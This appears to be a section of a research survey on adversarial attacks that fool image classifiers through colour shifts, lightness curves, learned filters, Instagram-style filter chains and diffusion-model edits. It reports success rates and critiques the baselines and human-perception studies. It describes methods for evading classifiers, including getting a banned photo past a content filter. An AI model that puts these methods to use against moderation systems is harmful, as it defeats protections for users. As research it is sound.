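The number of parameters limits which images an attacker can reach, but not how far those images lie from the original. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described an attack with just two parameters. It uses HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (roughly, how bright it is). For a pixel with red, green and blue levels R, G and B, the value and saturation are

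V = max(R, G, B)

S = (V − min(R, G, B)) / V

A red pixel with red, green and blue levels of (200, 40, 40) out of 255 has a value of 200, a saturation of 160/200 = 0.8 and a hue of 0 degrees. Shifting the hue by 60 degrees, with saturation and value unchanged, makes it yellow, with levels of (200, 200, 40). This raises the green level by 160, which is 40 times an L-infinity limit of 4/255. If a whole 224 by 224 image had this colour, the L2 size of the change would be √50,176 × 160/255, or about 141, compared with at most 6.1 for noise within the 4/255 limit.

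The attack shifts every pixel by the same two amounts, δ_H and δ_S:

H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S′ = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

V′ = V

Hue is a fraction of a full turn here, so 60 degrees is 1/6. Hosseini and Poovendran leave value unchanged because they think it carries the object's structure, and people tend to name objects by shape more than by colour. But value isn't the same as lightness. A common greyscale formula, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, gives about 88 for the red pixel and 182 for the yellow one. A hue shift can therefore change the contrast between parts of a picture as well as their colours.

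Random search is enough to find shifts that fool the classifier, because there are only two parameters, hue and saturation. The researchers tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image and stopped when the classifier gave a wrong label. They allowed any hue shift from the start but widened the range of saturation shifts gradually, so that the search would find milder changes first.

On CIFAR-10, the colour shifts found by the search cut the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against small pixel changes did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. This isn't surprising, since a hue shift can change pixels by far more than such training covers. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted copies, it kept 69.1% accuracy under attack, though they expected it to remain vulnerable to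 other kinds of change.

A targeted version of the attack produced the chosen class 35.4% of the time, or for a little over three of the nine wrong classes per image. Bhattad and colleagues found that such shifts almost never produced the chosen class on ImageNet photographs. Shifts set by only two numbers can usually make a classifier mislabel an image, but they seldom produce a particular wrong label.

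### Recolouring with natural colours

A hue shift can turn faces green and skies purple. In *ColorFool*, Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) tried to avoid this by dividing the image into regions with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a kind of object. The attack leaves people unchanged, recolours plants, sky and water within natural ranges, and can give everything else, such as walls and curtains, any colour. It changes only the a and b channels of CIELAB and keeps the lightness.

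The natural ranges are still wide. Suppose the *a* values in a patch of grass run from −40 to −10, where negative means green. The attack may add the same number, anywhere from −88 to +10, to every value, which keeps the patch between −128 and 0, on the green side of neutral. Each region gets its own pair of shifts, so ColorFool is more like several filters than one. The search is again random and needs only the predicted label. It scales the shifts up with each trial, so the early attempts are mild.

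Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool against three networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and the much older AlexNet) on three sets of images: 3,000 ImageNet photographs, the CIFAR-10 test set, and pictures of 60 kinds of private scene. The attack changed the predicted label for 92% to 100% of the images. Protecting natural colours reduced its success only slightly. A version that recoloured every region freely fooled ResNet-50 on 94.8% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 91.7% for the standard version, and transferred about equally well.

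The researchers also ran the attack 500 times on 13 photographs. The colours differed from run to run, but most runs on a given photograph ended in the same wrong label. So the wrong label seems to depend more on the photograph than on the colours. One explanation is that each photograph has a runner-up class, which the classifier chooses when the colours no longer point to the right one.

Natural Color Fool takes its colours from photographs of real scenes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, built a library with 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object, such as cars or mountains. The attacker needs a substitute model, whose gradients are available, and relies on transfer to the real target. The attack has four steps:

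1. It segments the image, picks a random distribution from the library for each kind of object in it, and mixes these in proportion to the area each object covers. The result is a target palette.
2. It does this for 50 palettes, recolours the image with each, and keeps the one that misleads the substitute model most.
3. It fine-tunes the recolouring in 15 gradient steps.
4. It repeats the first three steps ten times and keeps the best result.

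The recolouring itself is one rule for all pixels:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here x is a pixel's colour in CIELAB, μ is the average colour of the image and μ_H is the average colour of the target palette. T is a 3 by 3 matrix that stretches and rotates the image's colours so that their spread matches the palette's. During fine-tuning, each entry of T can change by at most 0.2. The edit has twelve parameters, nine in T and three in μ_H. Two pixels that start with the same colour still match afterwards, even if they belong to different objects.

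Yuan and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, using ResNet-18 as the substitute model. The attack fooled ResNet-18 92.9% of the time, compared with 100% for cAdv, but it transferred much better to other models. ResNet-50 misclassified 66.7% of the attack's images, compared with 41.2% of cAdv's and 7.5% of the unaltered photographs. VGG-19 misclassified 72.1% (11.4% unaltered), and the vision transformer DeiT-S 32.8% (5.8% unaltered). However, the changes the attack makes may be noticeable. In ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected, people found both hue-shifted images and those from Natural Color Fool more modified than the originals.

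As one defence, Yuan and colleagues converted images to greyscale before VGG-19 classified them, which is a fairly direct test of whether colour misleads the network. With Inception-v3 as the substitute model, Natural Color Fool raised VGG-19's error rate on colour images from 11.4% to 57.7%. In greyscale, the error rate was 26.7% for unaltered images and 37.9% for attacked ones. The increase caused by the attack therefore fell from 46 percentage points to 11. For the hue shift, it fell from 34 points to 7. Colour accounted for most of the attacks' effect, and changes in lightness probably explain some of the rest. However, converting to greyscale also more than doubled the error rate on unaltered images.

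### One curve for all pixels

A hue shift is a special case of a colour function, which gives a pixel a new colour based on its current one, regardless of the pixel's position. ReColorAdv, an attack that Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in 2019, searches a broader range of these functions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* describes the attack as learning one function that misleads the classifier and applying it to every pixel. For example, if one brick turns slightly orange, all bricks of exactly the same original colour do too.

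In tests by Yuan and colleagues, ReColorAdv fooled ResNet-18 98.6% of the time, and 38.1% of those images also fooled ResNet-50. When they made the images using Inception-v3 instead, only 15.9% fooled ResNet-50, about twice the error rate on unaltered photographs. They attribute the weak transfer to ReColorAdv's limits, which keep its colour changes fairly small.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, applied the same idea to lightness alone. Their attack, the Adversarial Lightness Attack, leaves the two colour channels of CIELAB untouched and passes the lightness through a curve made of straight pieces, much like the curves tool in a photo editor. With T pieces of slope θ₁ to θ_T, a pixel of lightness x (from 0 to 1) that falls in piece t gets the new lightness

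F(x) = (T / Σθ) · [θ_t · (x − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θ_(t−1)) / T]

Suppose a lightness curve has four equal-width pieces with slopes 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The slopes add up to 4, so the scaling factor is 1. A pixel of lightness 0.3 falls in the second piece and becomes 2 × 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35. A pixel of lightness 0.6 falls in the third and becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.80. The real attack uses 64 pieces and tunes their slopes in 100 gradient steps.

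Huang and colleagues began with curves that only rise, so that lighter parts of the picture stay lighter. These fooled ResNet-50 on 84.3% of 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Success rose to 94.2% when they also allowed falling stretches, which can make a bright area darker than its surroundings, and to 99.0% when they added random starting slopes. But the images now looked unnatural. The final version keeps the lightness within the original photograph's range and penalises flat stretches, which merge different shades into one. It succeeded on 97.5% of the photographs. The 84.3% result is perhaps more informative, because those curves brighten or darken tones as a photo editor might, without reversing light and dark.

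Across four networks, the final version succeeded on 96% to 99% of images, and 19% to 45% transferred to other networks. Results were similar on Places-365, a collection of scene images.

The researchers also tested the attack with real lighting. They photographed an object, computed a 16-piece lightness curve that fooled ResNet-50, arranged lamps to imitate the result and took a second photograph. The attack succeeded for 80% of the 50 objects they tested. An attacker at a real site could do the same without touching the object. However, the researchers didn't compare these results with those from lamps moved at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much the computed curve contributed.

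Transfer rates for this family of attacks vary a good deal between laboratories, so a single rate is only a rough guide. Adversarial Color Enhancement, from Zhao, Liu and Larson, bends a curve for each colour channel in much the same way. Of the images it made using VGG-19, 46.2% fooled ResNet-50 in tests by Huang and colleagues, and 18.0% did in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Both teams kept the attack's original settings but used different photographs.

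### Networks that imitate a filter

Another group of attacks starts with a familiar filter and trains a small network to reproduce its effect with slight deviations that mislead the classifier. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) does this for detail enhancement, which makes edges and fine texture crisper. The network learns to split the image into a smooth version and the remaining detail. The attack then amplifies the detail in the lightness channel and reassembles the image with its original colours. The loss is the sum of two terms. The first compares the smooth version with the output of a standard smoothing filter, and the second is the gap between the logit of the original class and the highest other logit.

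Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, extended the method to other filters and called the result FilterFool. The attacker chooses an ordinary filter and computes the change δ_e it makes to the image. A network then learns a change δ that misleads the classifier but stays close to δ_e, as measured by squared error and the similarity score SSIM. The attacker trains the network from scratch for each image, for up to 3,000 rounds. FilterFool's output looks like that of a filter with few parameters, but the network has seven or eight layers and around 30,000 weights. In a test where 33 people compared FilterFool images with ordinary filtered versions, 83% of the answers were that the two looked the same.

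FilterFool is also designed to cause larger mistakes. ImageNet has 130 labels for dogs alone, and an attack that changes the label from one breed to another counts as a success. Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and trained FilterFool to move the predicted label into a different group. The table shows how often each attack changed the label of 3,000 ImageNet photographs. All the adversarial images were made to fool ResNet-50.

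| Attack | New label, ResNet-50 | New group, ResNet-50 | New label, ResNet-18 | New label, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% | 40.5% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 89.0% | 40.6% | 54.0% | 77.0% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 40.0% | 34.6% | 59.2% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 37.4% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 17.5% |
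| FilterFool, gamma correction | 99.9% | 99.9% | 29.2% | 40.2% |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 100% | 100% | 40.7% | 52.3% |

More than half of the hue shift's successes were mistakes within a group. An attacker who wants a classifier to miss a weapon gains nothing if it labels a revolver as a rifle, so the second column is often the better measure.

The high success rates in the last column are less impressive than they look. AlexNet labels only about half of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Any change from the network's original prediction counts as a success here, and low-confidence predictions are easy to change. ColorFool's transfer rate was only 11.4% in the opposite direction, from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

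### Chains of Instagram-style filters

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, worked with imitations of five Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Juno, for instance, intensifies reds and yellows, while Gingham lowers highlights and saturation for a faded look. Each filter has two settings. An intensity controls its characteristic effect, and a strength s blends the filtered image x* with the original x:

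output = (1 − s) · x + s · x*

At s = 0 the filter has no effect, and at s = 1 it applies in full. A chain of five filters is defined by ten settings and the order in which the filters are applied.

The search imitates evolution. It begins with ten random chains of filters, combines pairs of them, swaps some filters at random and keeps the best chains. It scores each chain on how many labels it changes and how rarely a detector flags the results. An inner search tunes the settings of each new chain. Both searches use only the model's outputs and don't need gradients.

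The attack is universal, meaning it produces one chain for all images. Baia and colleagues tuned the chain on 200 CIFAR-10 images and applied it unchanged to the other 9,800 test images. It changed the label of 56% to 64% of them, depending on the inner search. Attacks tuned separately for each image have much higher success rates, but this one requires querying the model only while building the chain, which anyone can then apply to any number of images.

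The experiment used one small network with four convolutional layers, and the researchers left for later work the question of whether the attack transfers to other networks. Longer chains of filters didn't always change more labels. With one version of the inner search, three filters changed 46.5% of labels on the tuning images, four changed 43.5% and five changed 70%. Testing the same five filters at their default settings would show how much of the effect came from the search and how much from the heavy editing.

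Baia, Milani and Poggioni (2021) later added a measure of image quality to the search, to discourage ugly results, in *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*. GLoFool (Agarla, 2024) combines the filter chain with ColorFool's approach by applying a combination of enhancement filters to the whole image and then recolouring segmented regions in growing steps.

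Filters can also mislead models that answer in words. In *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro (2023) used combinations of Instagram filters or random recolouring by region to attack a model that names the activity in a picture and gives a reason. In an example on their poster, one answer is ballet, because of the woman's outfit and the studio, and the other is ballroom, because she is dancing with a partner. The model can therefore give a fluent reason even when its answer is wrong.

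### Ordinary filters without a search

Some of these attacks have also been compared with random edits of the same kind. Hosseini and Poovendran found that a single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of CIFAR-10 images. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the attack fooled it on about 94% of the images it had first classified correctly. Each try was an edit that an ordinary photo program could make, and the attacker's advantage came from being able to check the classifier's answer and try again.

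In the FilterFool experiments, Shamsabadi and colleagues applied four ordinary filters to the 3,000 ImageNet photographs. A log transformation, which brightens dark areas, changed ResNet-50's label for 6% of them. Nonlinear detail enhancement changed 29%, strong gamma correction 39% and strong linear detail enhancement 51%. The last two settings are much stronger than a casual edit. Gamma correction raises each brightness value to the power 1/γ, and at the γ of 5 used in this test, a dark grey of 0.2 becomes a light grey of 0.72. FilterFool imitated the same filters and changed the label nearly every time, whatever their strength.

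The same experiments also cover attackers who don't have the target's weights. The next table gives the share of photographs that ResNet-50 labelled differently after filtering, for the two filters whose settings match throughout.

| Images shown to ResNet-50 | Nonlinear detail | Log transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no search | 29% | 6% |
| FilterFool, made for ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% |
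| FilterFool, made for ResNet-18 | 33.1% | 14.6% |
| FilterFool, made for AlexNet | 32.4% | 15.4% |

With detail enhancement, images tuned to fool one network fool another only three or four percentage points more often than images put through the plain filter. EdgeFool, which enhances detail with the same settings, shows no gain over the plain filter. Its images fooled ResNet-50 28% of the time when made for ResNet-18 and 27% when made for AlexNet. Most of the apparent transfer is probably the network's ordinary weakness to crisp detail. The log transformation is gentler, so the plain filter causes fewer errors and tuning accounts for more than half of the transferred errors.

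In Natural Color Fool too, a large change of colours mattered more for transfer than fine adjustment to the substitute model. When Yuan and colleagues removed the colour library and left only the gradient tuning, images made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 14.2% of the time. The rate was 33.0% when they kept the library but removed the tuning and the repeats, so that the attack used the best of 50 natural recolourings. The full attack reached about 48%.

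A strong but innocent edit can fool a network about as often as a transferred attack does, so an operator who sees a cluster of errors on filtered pictures can't infer an attack from the errors alone. The distinguishing sign of an attacker is repetition, such as many versions of one picture that differ only in colour or contrast.

These baselines vary by network, and most of the networks tested here are old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-50 from 2015. Among the models without special defences that Yuan and colleagues tested, DeiT-S made the fewest errors on unaltered photographs and also resisted Natural Color Fool best. Newer models may well tolerate ordinary filters better still, and in tests by Xue and colleagues, cAdv images transferred from other networks barely raised LLaVA's error rate. But an attacker who can query a model directly can run a random search like Hosseini and Poovendran's,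 and a low transfer rate does not protect against that.

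## Experiments that edit images with generative models

Image generators can make changes that a photo filter can't, such as making a road wet or putting fog behind a parked car. Since 2023, researchers have used diffusion models, such as the freely available Stable Diffusion, to attack classifiers. These attacks generally transfer to other classifiers more often than the colour attacks do. They also tend to keep less of the original photograph, and some don't start from a photograph at all, which makes it harder to say what their success rates measure.

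### How a diffusion model rebuilds an image

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An encoder network turns a 224 by 224 colour image into a grid of 28 by 28 positions with four numbers at each, so each position represents a patch of about 8 by 8 pixels. The latent holds 3,136 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the original image. A decoder network turns the latent back into pixels.

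Between the encoder and the decoder, another network removes noise from latents. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, give the usual formula for a latent z₀ after t steps of added noise:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the proportion of noise increases. Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.64, one number in the latent is 0.5 and the noise at that point is 1. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. A network that estimated the noise perfectly could recover the original as (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. Real estimates are imperfect, so the generator removes the noise in many small steps. Each estimate depends on the whole latent and on a text description called the prompt.

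A generator that starts from pure noise produces a new image. To edit an existing photograph, an attacker first runs the generator's steps backwards, which is called DDIM inversion. This gives a noisy latent from which the generator can rebuild almost the same photograph. The attacker changes that latent slightly, then runs the generator on it to produce the edited photograph.

A small change to the latent can alter texture, lighting or background coherently because the remaining denoising steps adjust the surrounding detail to fit. The network has learned from natural images which colours, surfaces and shadows occur together. The decoder also spreads each change over a patch of pixels. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on 100 images and found that changing the latent produced much broader, smoother variations than changing pixels did.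 Early denoising steps settle the layout and later ones fill in detail, so a change to a very noisy latent can rearrange the scene, while a change near the end mostly affects surfaces.

### Changing the latent of a photograph

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which stays close to the end of the process. It inverts the photograph by five steps out of 20 and then adjusts the latent in 30 rounds to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

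- The attack loss falls as a substitute classifier becomes less confident in the correct label.
- The transfer loss uses the generator's cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture it places the named object. The loss falls as the attention spreads evenly over the image. The hope is that an object the generator can't locate will also confuse other classifiers.
- The structure loss uses self-attention maps, which show which parts of the picture resemble one another. It penalises differences between the maps of the altered and unaltered latents, and so holds the layout in place.

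Using fewer inversion steps does the most to preserve the picture. Jianqi Chen and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a neural network. Lower values mean more similar sets. Unaltered photographs scored 57.8 against ImageNet. The attack scored 97.9 with ten inversion steps and 66.7 with five, and the other safeguards lowered the score further, to 62.3. The transfer loss lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

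DiffAttack edits images with a diffusion model. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it cut that network's accuracy from 92.7% to 3.7%, and the average accuracy of ten other networks from 89% to 39.2%. The best pixel-noise attack in the comparison cut the same average to 40.9%. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, two pixel-noise attacks transferred better than DiffAttack.

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, has more freedom. It inverts the photograph through all 50 steps, using a caption that another model writes, and adds a change δ to the resulting noise. It looks for the δ that maximises

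L_ce(F(x′), y) − 0.1 · MSE(x′, x), with no entry of δ larger than 0.1

L_ce is the classifier's loss on the correct label y, and MSE is the average squared difference between the new image x′ and the original x. The caption, the limit on δ and the MSE term preserve the content, but nothing specifically preserves the layout. To save memory, the attack treats all 50 steps as multiplication by a constant of about 14.6 instead of computing the gradient through them.

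ACA can change shape, texture and colour together. In one example, a hot-air balloon's fabric and the sky both look different. Sometimes the subject itself changes, which Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues attribute to captions that describe the photograph poorly.

Images that ACA made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled nine other networks 59.5% of the time on average. In the same test, Natural Color Fool reached 41.9%, cAdv 32.0%, tAdv 26.0% and ColorFool 17.2%. The older attacks did better on ResNet-50 itself, where tAdv succeeded 99.0% of the time and ACA 88.3%. Rebuilding the picture with the diffusion model explains very little of ACA's success, because the networks got 7.4% of photographs wrong when they were rebuilt without an attack, compared with 6.8% of unaltered photographs.

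In 2026, Shaar and colleagues dropped the denoising steps and adjusted only the encoder's latent, with a penalty on pixel changes above 16/255. Their images, made using ResNet-50, fooled eight other networks 89% of the time on average, compared with 46% for DiffAttack in the same test. Denoising therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but it seems to help hide the changes. In a separate test, eight people took only 19% of these images for originals, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's.

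Pan and colleagues reduced the memory that a diffusion attack needs from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes by making each step exactly reversible, so the program can recompute earlier latents instead of storing them. They also confined the attack to the broad, smooth part of the latent. This made the images resemble the originals more closely but lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, which doesn't support their argument that the restriction improves transfer. In their main comparison on ResNet-50, the complete attack transferred 62.7% of the time, slightly more often than DiffAttack (60.9%) and ACA (60.5%) and much more often than cAdv (40.9%) and ReColorAdv (39.4%). The error rate on unaltered photographs was about 11%.

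### Generating a new image between two classes

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, generate images from noise and a prompt instead of editing a photograph. They try to imitate natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered images that a classifier gets wrong. Such images often contain something typical of another class. For example, a classifier that associates sharks with the ocean may fail on a shark lying on sand.

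NatADiff steers the generator with two prompts. One names the true class, such as "burger", and the other names both classes, such as "banana and burger". At each denoising step, the attack works out how each prompt changes the noise estimate and combines the two changes:

(1 − μ) · ω · v_burger + μ · ρ · v_both

Here ω and ρ set the strength of the prompts, and μ sets the mix. The attack starts with μ at 0.2 and raises it if the image fails to fool the classifier. It also follows the classifier's gradient, averaged over several transformed copies of the image so that fine noise tends to cancel out. Only the prompts keep the image in its true class.

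Images made with ResNet-50 fooled eight other classifiers 52% of the time on average when the attack picked the wrong class at random, and 64% when it picked the class most similar in meaning. In the same test, ACA reached 50%, DiffAttack 42% and Natural Color Fool 30%.

This comparison overstates NatADiff's effect because the control is the 5.7% error rate on real photographs, not the error rate on ordinary images from the same generator. Another result in the paper suggests that classifiers get many of those ordinary images wrong too. Collins and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that adds only the classifier's gradient, and they describe its images as nearly identical to what the generator would have produced without it. Small changes of that kind to photographs raise other classifiers' error rate only from about 6% to 7%, yet these generated images fooled the other classifiers 31%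 of the time with randomly chosen targets. Much of that 31% is probably ordinary error on generated images, so NatADiff's extra guidance would account for a gain of about 20 percentage points.

Choosing a similar class may also leave the picture without a single correct label, for example if it is halfway between two breeds of terrier. The success rate still counts any answer other than the intended true class as a mistake.

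### Searching through written instructions

The attacks so far need the weights of at least one classifier. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, need only the confidence scores that the target returns. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack searches through editing instructions in ordinary language, and scores each instruction p by a margin:

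J(p) = max_(c≠y) F_c(x_p) − F_y(x_p)

Here x_p is the photograph after the edit, F_c is the classifier's confidence in class c, and y is the correct class. Suppose the classifier gives the correct dog breed 0.70 and the next class 0.20, a margin of −0.50. If adding fog changes the scores to 0.45 and 0.35, the margin rises to −0.10. If adding snow on the ground then changes them to 0.38 and 0.42, the margin is +0.04 and the classifier is wrong.

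Each round of the attack has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemma 4 E4B, receives the photograph, its label and a record of earlier attempts. It writes three instructions, one for the background, one for the weather and atmosphere, and one for the material or colour of surfaces.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2 klein, applies each instruction to the original photograph.
3. The attack sends the three results to the classifier and computes their margins.
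4. If any margin is positive, Gemma compares the edited image with the original. The attack ends if Gemma finds the edit plausible and the subject unchanged.
5. Otherwise, the attack takes the best instruction and tries adding the others one at a time, keeping each addition only if the margin rises. Any combination that fools the classifier goes through the same check.

In the next round, Gemma refines the best of its three instructions and avoids what the others had in common. The attack may send the classifier at most 100 images per photograph.

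Song and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. It fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of them, four newer networks on between 87% and 91%, and MambaVision, the most resistant of the eight classifiers, on 77.9%. The attack succeeded most often against two adversarially trained networks, at 95.9% and 97.7%. Successful attacks took an average of 9.1 queries on ResNet-50 and 14.5 on MambaVision. If each failed attack used all 100 queries, the averages over all photographs would be about 14 and 33, still few enough for an attacker to manage by hand.

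The strongest earlier query attack in the comparison, MCGAttack, had a success rate of 82.6% against ResNet-50 but only 20.9% against MambaVision. Attacks of this kind mostly limit how much they change the pixels, while the scenario attack has no such limit, so the gap between the two attacks doesn't show how much the search method contributes.

### What the success rates include

The main success rates seem to leave out photographs that the classifier got wrong before editing. The rate for ConvNeXt, for instance, is 87.22%, and no whole number of images out of 1,000 gives that percentage.

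Repeated attempts probably explain part of the success, as they did for random hue shifts. But the guidance and the combining of instructions also helped, since success fell clearly when Song and colleagues removed them.

The naturalness check is a weaker point because no people took part in it. Gemma both writes the instructions and judges the results, so it may miss faults in the kinds of picture its instructions describe. The search also favours such faults, since an edit that hides or distorts the subject tends to raise the margin. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) notes that changing a text instruction too much can lose the intended meaning, and that an attack that relies on CLIP to check the meaning may fail to find images that fool CLIP itself. Having people label a sample of the accepted images would show how many of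 the successes are real.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the instructions work on other photographs. They applied instructions that had fooled one classifier, unchanged, to 21,500 new images, 50 from each of 430 classes. Averaged over 11 classifiers, the success rate was between 42% and 44%, depending on which classifier the instructions came from. They conclude that certain natural changes can be reused to fool classifiers.

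This figure counts every edited image that a classifier got wrong. Song and colleagues do not report or subtract errors on the unedited images. ResNet-50 misclassified 49% of the images edited with instructions found using another network, Swin. The standard ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested misclassified 24% of unaltered images. If ResNet-50 had a similar error rate on these classes, about half of the apparent successes would have occurred without any edit. Song and colleagues also describe no naturalness check on the new images, so edits that removed or replaced the subject would count as successes too.

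The results for individual classifiers also suggest that general error rates matter a great deal. Instructions found on Swin fooled Swin on only 37% of the new images, compared with 89% in the original search, and they fooled ResNet-50 more often. If the instructions mainly exploited a weakness of Swin, they should work best on Swin.

A simpler version of the attack, without the guidance or the combining of instructions, scored between 27% and 31% in the same test. The full attack scored 12 to 15 percentage points higher, but better instructions don't account for all of that gain. If an attack found no instruction for a class, all 50 images of that class counted as failures, so a version that found instructions for more classes would score higher even if the instructions were no more effective. The experiment makes some reuse plausible, but measuring it would require running the unedited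 images through the same classifiers.

### Transfer and resemblance to the original

Song and colleagues also compared their attack with older colour attacks and other generative ones. The table covers images made to fool Swin. The last column shows their similarity to the originals, measured using features from the vision model DINOv2, with 1 as the maximum.

| Attack | Success on Swin | Average on ten other networks | Similarity to original |
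|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 60.6% | 27.7% | 0.95 |
| Natural Color Fool | 83.6% | 31.5% | 0.96 |
| DiffAttack | 89.8% | 55.3% | 0.75 |
| ACA | 80.8% | 60.3% | 0.53 |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | 89.3% | 52.6% | 0.78 |

The generative attacks transferred about twice as often as the colour attacks, but they also changed the images much more by this measure. ACA transferred best and had the lowest similarity, so part of its advantage may come from making larger changes. A fairer test would compare the attacks at equal similarity. DINOv2 is also only a stand-in for human judgment. In a study by Fazlija and colleagues, participants rated images from DiffAttack, ACA and a third diffusion attack, AdvPP, as more modified than the originals.

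### When an edit becomes a new scene

Generative attacks differ widely in how much of the photograph they keep. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, keep nearly all of it. They decode the latent before and after the change, and add only the difference to the original photograph:

x′ = x + G(z′) − G(z)

G is the decoder, z is the original latent and z′ is the changed one. Most of the decoder's reconstruction errors cancel out, so fine detail survives. This attack needs only the classifier's top label, but it can take thousands of queries.

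NatADiff keeps only the class name. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test that uses no original photograph and searches for prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". Its success rate is the share of all generated images that the classifier misclassifies. The size of a step in the latent also doesn't determine whether an image counts as an edit. *AdvDiff* (2023) notes that changing the latent in a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator, can produce a picture with entirely different content.

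The Adversarial Scenario Attack falls between these cases. Some of its edits, such as adding fog or a new coat of paint, leave the subject and its surroundings recognisable, so it seems reasonable to call the results modified photographs. Others keep the subject but replace its surroundings, for example by moving a dog from a living room to a beach. The overall success rates combine both kinds of edit, so they don't show how often the attack needed a new background.

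New scenes can have more than one correct label. ImageNet includes the classes "lakeside" and "seashore", so a classifier that answers "seashore" for the dog on the beach is arguably correct. Song and colleagues partly address this by counting an attack as failed if the classifier's answer is a class named in the instruction, which happened in 0.9% to 6.5% of instructions. Their rule doesn't cover objects or places that the editor adds without an explicit instruction.

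When an edit creates a new scene, such as a dog on a beach, researchers need to know the classifier's error rate on ordinary photographs of dogs on beaches, as well as whether it recognised the original image. If that error rate is high, the attack exploits a general weakness that will also affect honest users, but if it is low, something more specific to the edited image is misleading the classifier.

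Whether the distinction matters to an attacker depends on what the picture is for. Someone who wants to get a particular banned photograph past a content filter has to preserve whatever makes it worth sharing, though perhaps not the background. A spammer who makes advertisements from scratch has no original photograph to preserve.

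## Studies of whether people notice the changes

Researchers who alter an image's colours or texture often describe the result as natural-looking or imperceptible, but tests on people have given conflicting results. Bhattad and colleagues asked 598 crowd workers to pick the realistic image from pairs in which one had been altered. The workers picked the altered image 47.6% of the time for the colour attack cAdv and 43.3% for the texture attack tAdv, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Images from cAdv averaged −1.67, compared with 0.92 for real photographs, and people also noticed the changes from the other five attacks in the study.

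### Picking the realistic image of a pair

Bhattad and colleagues ran their test on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each attack, they combined 200 altered images with unaltered ones to make 600 pairs. Each pair appeared for three seconds, and at least ten workers judged it. The researchers excluded anyone who finished the study in under 30 seconds.

If a share d of viewers spot the altered image and the rest guess, viewers will pick it (1 − d)/2 of the time. On that assumption, a score of 47.6% means about 5% of viewers spotted the change, and 43.3% means about 13%. These are the highest scores for cAdv and tAdv respectively. With other settings, scores fell as low as 42.7% for cAdv and 40.6% for tAdv. Even 47.6% is probably not pure chance. Each attack received at least 6,000 judgements, and if these were independent, guessing would usually give a score within about 1.3 percentage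 points of 50%.

The test was also not very sensitive. The researchers compared cAdv with a strong version of the repeated gradient-sign attack, whose largest pixel change averaged 0.347, or about 88/255. Workers still picked these noisy images 33.2% of the time, so by the same formula only a third of viewers spotted them. Bhattad and colleagues argue that cAdv hides large changes better than noise does. The result supports this, although the noise was also larger than cAdv's changes in L2 size. Since most viewers missed noise this strong, a score near 50% doesn't rule out changes that a careful viewer would see.

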